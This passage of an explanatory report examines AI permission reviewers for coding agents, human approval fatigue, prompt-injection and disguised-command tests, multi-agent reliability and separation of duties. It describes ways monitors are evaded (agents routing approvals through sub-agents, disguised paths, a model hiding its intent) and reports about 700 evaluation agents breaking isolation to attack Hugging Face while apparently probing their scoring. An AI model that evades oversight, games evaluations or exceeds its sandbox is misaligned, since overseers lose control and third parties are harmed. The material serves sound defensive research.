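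According to its current documentation, the user can lift a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough because it leaves out the branch. Each approval normally covers only one action.

Prohibitions apply more broadly. If the user writes "don't push", auto mode blocks every push until the user withdraws the instruction. But the reviewer finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and the instruction may be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session to save space. A rule in the settings file isn't lost when the session is condensed.

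Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode soon after its release on this kind of ambiguity in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for server and software maintenance in which the aim was clear but the target, the extent or the risk was not. "Clean up old branches" would fit this set. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful ones.

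Part of this comes from the design, because edits to project files never reach the reviewer, and these made up 93 of the 253 actions. Agents often made such edits when the usual command-line tool was missing, because changing the files that record a system's state can have the same effect as running the command. But auto mode also did badly on the 160 actions that reached the reviewer, missing 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones.

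Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. How many harmful actions auto mode misses in daily use depends partly on how often people write such requests. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since then, so the figures may be out of date, but they still suggest that the reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on how precise the request is.

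### A thousand testers

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode directly with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command never ran.

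The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
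| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have let 110 commands through and stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is barely more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers added little because they caught few commands, not because they missed the same ones as auto mode. The correlation between their misses and auto mode's was only about 0.09, far lower than between most pairs of AI judges. A person who caught 60% of what auto mode let through would have stopped about 70 more commands, but we can't tell from this experiment how often a careful developer would do that.

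Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change. The testers may have tired, which would fit Aghion and Tirole's model of the overloaded principal, or those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so nobody measured the same person early and late.

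These testers were probably less careful than real users. They had no code or customers of their own to lose, and their job was presumably to finish the session. The commands were also the kind auto mode is designed to stop. People might have done better relative to auto mode on a command that looks harmless but would delete something a colleague needs, at least if they knew the colleague.

The experiment didn't measure false alarms either, so auto mode could have scored well just by refusing a lot. Its 0.4% false alarm rate on staff traffic makes that unlikely, although that figure comes from a different test and an earlier version.

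Even with these reservations, the gap is very large, since real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode on this test. Auto mode probably catches more obvious dangers than a person who clicks "approve" out of habit. It is unclear whether it catches more than a person who reads every command. Anthropic's own engineers wrote in an earlier post that switching from careful manual approval to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

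### Do users read the prompts?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too, and OpenAI's AI reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets. The 97% rate therefore doesn't show that many people click through without reading, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do.

Comparing permission prompts with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they evidently read and judge them. The two rates still measure different things, since a user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem, whereas a user answering a permission prompt mainly decides whether one command may run.

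The settings people choose are stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff allowed every command beginning with "python". One person had set Codex to always allow a command that starts another Codex agent with its safeguards disabled. For people who choose such settings, the alternative to an AI reviewer is often no review.

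In an independent survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents. The survey covered seven types of action, such as reading secrets, running destructive commands and using the internet, and 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance, so reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to make people more careful about approving actions.

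Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear about and how carefully they review. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical or operational harm, also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types.

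Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved more without looking, and they did not add safeguards to compensate. Developers who inspected diffs (displays of exactly which lines a change adds or removes) were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets or personal data, and changes to production settings. This may be because a diff gives people something concrete to judge, or because people who inspect diffs are more careful in general.

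The survey relied on self-reports from people recruited through LinkedIn posts and a paid survey site, and the researchers discarded most of the 583 submissions as duplicate, rushed or otherwise unreliable. The survey can't show how many dangerous commands developers approve, but it suggests that the inattention in Anthropic's experiment isn't confined to paid testers.

### Harm in real sessions

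Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

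This evidence comes from users' own projects, unlike the experiment with testers. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they are hard to interpret. Suppose each way of working produced 10 harmful sessions out of the same total. If the safety system flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common. Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged each kind of session.

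The two groups of users may also have differed. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it, perhaps for different kinds of work. A fairer test would assign sessions to auto mode or manual approval at random and count harm in all of them. Anthropic had a good opportunity to run one when it changed the default.

Auto mode worked as intended in three incidents at Anthropic. In one, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control, which the reviewer blocked because it went far beyond the request. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software), and its queued deletions would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

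### Attacks through prompt injection

Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, tested agents against 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Auto-review, 5.83% of attacks succeeded.

Most of that difference comes from the models, not their reviewers. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access to the computer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, and Auto-review and the sandbox together cut that rate by more than two-thirds. The test excluded the protections built into each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

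Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, ran another set of synthetic attacks against auto mode's reviewer. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the stronger version caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee, especially against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could disguise a harmful request or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check.

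### What else would the reviewer have allowed?

In *AJAR*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers about actions that the agent could have taken but didn't need, because an agent that behaves well gives its reviewer no bad actions to catch. They used 97 office tasks in areas such as banking, messaging and travel. In one task, the agent has to read a landlord's letter and raise a rent payment by the amount given there. It doesn't need to redirect another payment to a stranger.

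Their score, which they call leakage, gives each unneeded action a weight from 1, for something like reading the wrong file, to 27, for an irreversible action that affects other people or moves money. It is

total weight of the unneeded actions allowed ÷ total weight of all unneeded actions offered

If a reviewer faces ten unneeded reads with a combined weight of 10 and one unneeded payment with a weight of 27, allowing only the reads gives a leakage of 10/37, or 27%. Allowing only the payment gives 27/37, or 73%.

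Auto mode's leakage was 30%, compared with 8% to 11% for four research systems using the same Claude model. Auto mode also allowed every step needed for 74 of 581 prompt injection attacks (13%), while the other systems each allowed at most 46 of 609 (8%). Those attacks would have worked only if the agent obeyed the injected text.

In return, auto mode refused only 1.3–2.5% of the actions that a task entitled the agent to take, while the research systems refused 5–32% of the same actions. Agents' task completion rate was 3.4 percentage points lower with auto mode than without it, and 35 points lower with one of the research systems.

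But a strict reviewer can still be useful. Progent, one of the research systems, writes a list of allowed actions for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. It refused 13% of the actions agents were entitled to take, yet they completed as many tasks with it as without it, and its leakage was about 10%.

The test is somewhat unfair to auto mode, which Anthropic designed to stop serious harm in coding, not to limit an agent to the bare minimum in a bank account. Sharma and colleagues could also score only the calls that the agent was willing to make, so they tested auto mode on fewer calls than the other systems. Auto mode gives a great deal of weight to what appears to come from the user, which bears on consent. It allowed every call when the researchers put the proposed call in the user's message, so they had to put it in the agent's background instructions instead.

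### Harm that the command doesn't show

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and the agent proposes `make clean`. This command runs whatever steps the project's Makefile (a file of build instructions) lists under "clean". Depending on the project, those steps might delete temporary files or the source code. A reviewer that sees only the command can't tell which.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a reviewer built to deal with this. Caper saves a copy of the agent's environment, disconnects the network and runs the command. It then gives an AI model a short report of what happened, including any changed files, secrets the command read and attempts to connect to the internet. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

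They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 matching tasks in which the tool was safe. They also used 682 tasks from SABER, a set of ordinary development requests with more varied dangers.

| Reviewer inside Claude Code | Harm with hidden dangers | Safe tasks where it blocked a needed command | Harm on SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% | 14.8% |
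| Caper | 6.9% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

Auto mode did poorly on the hidden dangers mainly because its input didn't reveal them. Wu, Chen and colleagues showed this by varying the input to their own reviewing model. Given only the conversation and the command, it let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked a needed command in 61.8% of the safe ones. When a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but false alarms stayed at 61.8%. When the reviewer was given the observed effects, harm was 7.8% and false alarms fell to 1.0%. This evidence let the reviewer tell dangerous commands from safe ones, whereas a stricter reviewer would only have blocked more of both.

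They also tested YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo any damage. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. A separate reviewer seems to make better use of such evidence than the agent does, which fits the earlier finding that models judge their own actions too leniently.

Wu, Chen and colleagues had an interest in Caper doing well, and they didn't test auto mode exactly as Anthropic runs it. Both the agent and the reviewer were models from other companies, so the 62.7% doesn't measure what Claude users face. Caper can't take back an email, so it has to block network traffic while it tries a command. A malicious program could also run harmlessly during the trial and do its damage later.

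The tests left out Auto-review because most of the harms they covered would never have reached it in its default sandbox. For example, the agent could have run the tool that overwrites the source code without review, since the file is inside the project folder.

### Do people catch the problem later, in the code?

If an AI reviewer answers the approval prompts, people can spend that time reviewing the finished code, but the available records suggest that they often don't. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma et al., 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had a review from a person. The share that a person read is probably higher, because some maintainers read a change without commenting.

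When people do review AI-written code, it takes them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for code by people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than those from people, although projects merged the agents' work faster on average. More comments don't necessarily mean more human attention, since agents wrote 72% of the comments in Duma and colleagues' data.

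Projects merge agents' pull requests more often after human review than after AI review, but this isn't good evidence that people find more bugs. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, a 2026 study of 3,109 pull requests, found that projects merged 68.37% of those that only people had reviewed and 45.20% of those that only AI tools had reviewed. Maintainers choose where to spend their time and may never look at a change they don't want, and a merge doesn't prove that the code is correct.

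The amount of code is a large part of the problem. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents write. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. It also cites research in which experienced developers controlled agents mainly by approving plans and checking results, without reading every line.

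Plans seem to be a good thing for a person to review. They are much shorter than the code, they come before any damage, and users already reject 39% of them. A plan to clean up old branches might show that the agent intends to delete branches on the server. If the user then replies "local branches only", the AI reviewer has a clear limit to enforce, and the user doesn't have to watch every command.

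## Does dividing the work among several agents make it more reliable?

If a task has five steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), assuming that errors are independent and every step has to be right. Giving each step to a different agent doesn't change this, but it adds four handoffs, where one agent passes its work, or an account of it, to the next. If each handoff preserves everything important 98% of the time, the success rate falls to 71%.

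A team of agents has to make up for the reliability it loses at handoffs. It can do this by making each step more reliable or by catching errors before they reach the next agent. In this example, raising the reliability of each step to 96.5% would bring the total back to 77%. Experiments can measure whether real teams do either of these things, but many published comparisons gave the team much more computing than the single agent, so any advantage may have come from the extra computing.

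### One agent and a team at equal cost

Five agents that discuss a question for three rounds call the model about 15 times. If they do better than one agent that answers once, the reason may be the discussion or the extra calls. To separate these effects, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares the two approaches with the same budget of thinking tokens. These are the pieces of words a model generates as it reasons before answering.

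They expected the single agent to do at least as well because of the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. It means that a summary of some evidence can't reveal more about a question than the evidence itself. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M a message that one team member writes from C for the next. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much C reveals about Y. Anything the second team member can work out from M, the single agent can also work out, since it could write the same message to itself and reason from there. The best possible use of C is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible use of M.

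The same loss affects authorisation, since an orchestrator's instructions to a sub-agent may not show what the user actually asked for.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it can see, which real models don't. It also doesn't settle whether one agent or several would do better with the same amount of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) explains this in *PACE* for a similar theorem. A real model can become more accurate by using more computation on the same evidence. Discussion among agents is one way to use it, but whether it is a good way has to be measured.

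Tran and Kiela tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers solve them in turn, and a last agent combines the results. In the debate team, two agents answer separately and criticise each other's answers before another agent settles on a final answer.

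| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

These are average accuracies over all models and questions. The teams clearly beat the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either to reason usefully. With larger budgets, debate nearly matched the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate beat the single agent by 3 to 5 percentage points at every budget from 500 tokens up. That gap shrank to 3 points or less when Tran and Kiela prompted the single agent to consider ambiguities in the question first.

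When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given 1,175 questions, the single agent got 124 right that the sequential team got wrong, and the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but it also tended to drift away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions the team alone got wrong, the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

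The models are from 2025, and they answered text-only questions without tools. The result is therefore strongest for short reasoning problems where all the information fits comfortably in one context.

### What discussion does to the answers

Comparing a team of agents with a vote is often fairer than comparing it with a single answer. In a vote, the same model answers the question several times independently, and the most common answer wins. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, including Tran and Kiela's. Five of them compared teams with both a single answer and repeated answers. Teams beat the single answer in 123 of 318 comparisons, but in 53 of those 123 they did not beat the repeated answers.

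Eight of the nine studies compared teams with repeated answers or with a single agent on a matched budget. On average, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower, and they were ahead in only 26% of the comparisons. Much of the apparent benefit of teams in these studies therefore disappears when the comparison is fairer. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the sample isn't random and can't show how often teams help in general.

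One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues (2025), separates the effect of discussion from the effect of extra answers particularly well. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A vote on five agents' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. After the agents debated, they were right 71.5% of the time, so the discussion undid some of the gain from asking five agents.

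A simple model in *PACE* shows how this can happen. In each round of discussion, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Average accuracy then rises only if it starts below

a / (a + b)

If a is 30% and b is 10%, this threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 66% after one round, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%, because there are many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. The model simplifies by assuming that a and b don't depend on how many of the other agents are right.

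Discussion also makes agreement less informative. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, debate 250 exam questions. They were right on 56.7%, compared with 58.1% for voting using a similar amount of computation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the debaters unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Anyone using several agents as a check should therefore collect each agent's verdict before the agents see each other's.

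Debate among agents can fail even when each agent knows something the others don't, which is when talking should in principle help more. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by splitting the evidence about four candidates among five agents. The evidence they all shared favoured the wrong candidate, and the pieces that only some of them held favoured the right one. After debating, the agents chose correctly in 18.2% of cases, less than the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the evidence was right in 92.5% of cases and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. The debating agents rarely shared what they knew, and every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of cases. In a smaller test, a larger model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did no better with split evidence, scoring 0%, but scored 100% with all of it.

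Some team designs do outperform a single agent. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 throughout. EvoAgent, which rewrites its agents' instructions as it runs, averaged 79.7%, compared with 76.7% for the single agent, and used 1.27 times as many tokens. The other five designs scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent.

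The results behind these averages differed widely between tasks. ChatEval, in which agents with assigned roles discuss an answer, beat the single agent by 22 points at following detailed instructions. But it scored 4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while the single agent scored 49%. In one run on simpler arithmetic problems, the agents changed 36 right answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to right ones.

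Fu and colleagues also ran the designs once on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. Jarvis, a design that plans a task and assigns its parts to separate workers, solved 77 tasks, while the single agent solved 62. Jarvis also used 28% fewer tokens. A single run is weak evidence, but these tasks are more like the work people give to agents than exam questions are.

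### Tasks too long for one context

A single agent keeps everything it has read and done in its context, and models tend to make more mistakes as the context grows. Anchan and Sen (2026) call this the attention tax in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. A team can avoid it by starting each agent in a fresh context, but then it loses information when a summary replaces the full history, which they call the handoff tax. They argue that researchers disagree about teams largely because their theories leave out one of these two effects.

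In the simplest version of their model, each agent does one step and the chance of failure rises steadily with the length of the context. The team then does better once the number of steps exceeds

2(h + λs) / (λk)

Here h is roughly the chance that a handoff loses something essential, s is the length of the summary in tokens, k is the number of tokens each step adds to the context, and λ is roughly the increase in the chance of failure per token. In their example, a step adds 400 tokens, a summary takes 300, every 1,000 tokens of context raise the chance of failure by about half a percentage point, and h is 2%. The formula gives 21.5, so the team does better when the task takes at least 22 steps. If h is 4%, the task must take at least 42. If longer contexts cause no extra errors, the team never does better, which is what Tran and Kiela conclude for an agent that uses its context perfectly.

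Anchan and Sen tested the model on bookkeeping. An agent had to update a balance through 20, 50 or 100 transactions. Some transactions released or reversed an earlier one and identified it only by reference number, so the agent had to remember the amount. The single agent worked in one long conversation. In the team, a new agent took over every five transactions and started from a short note the previous agent had written. Both setups used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model.

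| Transactions | Final balance right, single agent | Final balance right, team |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was under 2,000 tokens and 71% when it was over 36,000. Anchan and Sen used this increase and a separate measurement of how much handoffs hurt performance, but not the team's own results, to calculate that the team should start to outperform the single agent at 10 transactions, though with a wide margin of error (6 to 27). They didn't test fewer than 20 transactions, so they confirmed which performs better on longer tasks but not the number of transactions at which the team overtakes the single agent.

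The team and the single agent had equal budgets for each step, but the team's notes came on top of its budget. At 20 transactions the team wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, and at 100 about the same number. The single agent read about ten times as much at 100 transactions, because it reread its whole history at every step. Larger models may also handle contexts of this length much better, which would move the crossover to longer tasks.

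Wrong balances also spread from one agent to the next. Some transactions were fees, charged as a percentage of the current balance, so a wrong balance usually made the next fee wrong too. Late in the team's runs, agents got 283 of 340 fees wrong when the preceding balance was wrong, but only 3 of 55 when it was right. A new agent had only the note, so it couldn't recalculate the balance from the start. In work like this, a reviewer could check the balance against the original transactions before each handoff.

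The team's advantage came from fresh contexts. A single agent could get the same benefit by writing itself a note every five transactions and clearing its context, but it would also lose information in these handoffs to itself. The same kind of loss occurs when Claude Code condenses a long session and loses the user's instruction not to push.

Dividing a task helps most when its parts are mostly independent. Anchan and Sen cite a task from Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) that required working out several investors' results from transactions buried in long price tables. Experts designed a team with separate agents for each investor and ordinary code to coordinate them. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 with a vote to 96.5 with the team, at 16% higher cost. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much as the vote. The experts' design barely helped the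 older GPT-4o, whose score went from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because it couldn't do the individual parts reliably either.

If the steps do depend on each other, each handoff has to lose almost no information. Meyerson and colleagues, also cited by Anchan and Sen, completed a million-move puzzle without an error. They used a separate call for each move, took a vote on every move, and passed on the puzzle's full position instead of a summary. Few real tasks have a state that is so easy to write down in full. For a coding agent, the files can hold much of the state, but they don't record what the user asked for or ruled out.

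### A team that serves customers

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers 260 combinations of models, benchmarks and team designs, and proposes a general rule for when teams help. Adding agents helped when a single agent succeeded on fewer than about 45% of tasks and hurt when it succeeded on more. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help or hurt in 15 of the 16 combinations used as a check, although each check compared the single agent with the best of four teams. The statistical effect behind the rule also did not hold under a stricter test, and Kim, Gu and colleagues offer the rule as a practical guide, not a law.

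*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on customer service, where customers reveal information gradually and may ask for things the company's policy forbids. Another AI model played the customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company in about 7,950 conversations. The team consisted of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked things up and made changes, and an advisor on company policy. The team had a limit on output tokens, based on how many the single agent had used.

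The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed Yang and Shi's basic checks, and tied in the other. Over the 12 combinations in their main analysis, the team solved 28 percentage points fewer tasks on average. In the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, it solved 13 and 22 percentage points fewer. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent in those two combinations, and to do so it used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically used.

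However, this team was seriously flawed. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi had built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. A better team might have lost by less or even won, so the result is poor evidence against teams in general. It does illustrate a handoff problem, because the agent giving the orders didn't know what the agent carrying them out could do.

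Yang and Shi found no measurable reduction in forbidden changes to the database, even though the team included a policy advisor. More conversations ended because the team ran out of budget or failed to act. The advisor answered only when the orchestrator consulted it, and it could not block anything. Yang and Shi also designed a version in which the advisor could veto an order, but they have not tested it yet.

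### Dividing the authority

The customer-service team divided the work among several agents, but the orchestrator both chose what to change and gave the final order. Under separation of duties, the rule that keeps a billing clerk from also receiving payments, the agent that proposes an action can't approve it.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system Jing built with four roles. A planner proposes an action, a gate approves or refuses it, an executor runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor later reviews the records. The gate is an ordinary program with fixed rules, not an AI model, so no one can persuade it to make an exception. Jing tested it on harmful commands disguised to get past such rules, for example by writing the path to a protected file in an unusual way.

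| Set-up | Disguised attacks let through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple rules on the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Separating the roles helped, but nearly a third of the attacks still got through until Jing added a sandbox. The sandbox also caused all the refusals of harmless tasks. The gate approved actions in some folders that the sandbox protected, so those actions then failed. An organisation could avoid some of these refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same limits.

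The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the harmful commands in the real sandbox. Of these, 66 gave a usable test, and 5 of those 66 (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates are close, but the simulation had predicted that a different five commands would have an effect. Three of the five that actually did deleted files inside the agent's own folder. Another deleted a file on a different drive, which the sandbox should have protected.

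Jing also found that an approval has to apply to one exact action. In an early version, an agent could get approval for a file of commands and then change the file before it ran. The executor now compares the file with the approved version. This change raised the share of blocked attacks on the approval process from 61% to 90%. An agent could also use the same approval twice, until Jing made each one valid only once. The first problem also arises when someone approves an AI agent's script in a chat window and the agent can still edit it afterwards.

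For comparison, Jing asked three AI models to judge some of the same commands and told them to require approval for anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash let through 56 and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. These figures probably make the models look worse than they were, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would confirm its own request. A person answering those requests would have stopped some of the attacks. The figures are a reason not to let an agent approve its own requests, but they don't show how well the models recognise danger.

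### Agents that approve one another

Jing quotes a warning from the company Kovrr about separation of duties among agents. A person can't approve their own request, but "Agents can, by routing through each other." Suppose a company requires a second agent to approve every deletion on the server. An orchestrator that wanted to delete branches could start a sub-agent, tell it that the branches are old, and instruct it to approve. The records would show two agents and a valid approval, although the orchestrator had in effect decided alone. Two agents that regularly need each other's approval could also start accepting whatever the other sends, even if neither intends to evade the rule.

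Jing's gate avoids this because no agent can give it instructions, but he did not test agents that cooperate to get around it. When the reviewer is an AI model, the organisation has to make sure the author can't create it, write its instructions or choose which reviewer answers. Otherwise the author can keep asking different reviewers until one agrees.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that large numbers of agents don't necessarily restrain one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how the agents behaved. About 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security evaluation were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. According to METR, they seem to have been mainly trying to find out how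 the evaluation would score them.

About 500 agents did not take part in the attack, but that doesn't mean they objected to it or reported it. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If any agent did object, its objection neither stopped the others nor alerted OpenAI in time. Agents that share a goal may also share the reasons for breaking a rule to reach it, much as two models may share the same mistakes. An organisation shouldn't rely on one agent to stop the rest unless it has given that agent a separate task and the power to stop them.

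*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that tries to enforce this kind of separation in software. One model proposes a risky action and another judges it. The judge has no tools, so it can't carry out the action itself, and it proposes no risky actions of its own, so the two models can't trade approvals. If they can't find a safer way to do the work, the system asks a person.

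An L3M agent can start other agents and give them permissions, but only ones it already has, and it can't give itself new ones. An orchestrator therefore can't gain authority by creating a more powerful helper. Everything an agent's helpers spend comes out of its own allowance, so an orchestrator also can't get around its budget by creating fifty sub-agents and letting each spend £900.

L3M also separates writing a set of commands from authorising it. An agent may edit a Makefile, the file that defines what `make clean` does, but only a person can approve it for use. The approval covers the exact text the person read, and any later edit cancels the approval.

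Eisenach and colleagues have mathematically proved several of these properties for the code that makes the checks, including the limit on the permissions an agent can pass to a new helper. The proof for budgets covers only a single round of lending. They have also proved that, under the default settings, an agent can't skip review when an action is irreversible and no permission has limited it in advance. Proofs of this kind can't show that the reviewer will decide correctly.

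## Which actions are worth reviewing?

Every review takes time and resources, even when the reviewer is a model that answers in seconds, and reviewers sometimes stop harmless actions. An organisation therefore has to choose which of an agent's actions to review and how thoroughly. Dixon points out that official frameworks such as the EU AI Act and NIST's framework for managing AI risk cover what to monitor and document, but generally not how much authority to delegate. An organisation can roughly judge whether an action is worth reviewing by comparing the expected losses with and without a review.

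### When does a review pay for itself?

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful and L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. Without a review, the expected loss is p·L. A reviewer that catches a share r of harmful actions prevents the same share of that loss, so the review is worth p·r·L.

The organisation pays c for the review itself, every time. It also pays for false alarms. The action is harmless with probability 1 − p, the reviewer stops a harmless action with probability f, and each wrong stop costs b in delay and extra work. Review pays when

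p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·b

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful action costs $5,000, and stopping a harmless action costs $2. The catch rates below (83% and 13.6%) and the AI reviewer's false alarm rate (0.4%) come from Anthropic's tests of auto mode and of people answering permission prompts. The other numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Expected loss prevented per action | Expected cost per action |
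|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | 83% | $4.15 | $0.02 |
| Inattentive person | 13.6% | $0.68 | $1.00 |
| Careful person, after the AI reviewer | 95% | $0.81 | $5.00 |

The AI reviewer costs 1 cent for the review and slightly less than 1 cent for false alarms. The figure for the review is probably not too low, since Wu, Chen and colleagues put the model cost of their reviewer, Caper, at 1.9 cents for a whole task. Half of Caper's reviews took 3.2 seconds or less. Review by the inattentive person costs more than the harm it prevents, so on these numbers the organisation would do better with no review.

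The AI reviewer is worth its cost even if it performs much worse than Anthropic's figures suggest. In Ji and colleagues' test with vague requests, auto mode caught about 30% of the harmful actions that reached it and stopped about 32% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would prevent $1.49 of expected loss at a cost of about 65 cents. But if each wrong stop cost $5 instead of $2, the review would cost more than the loss it prevented.

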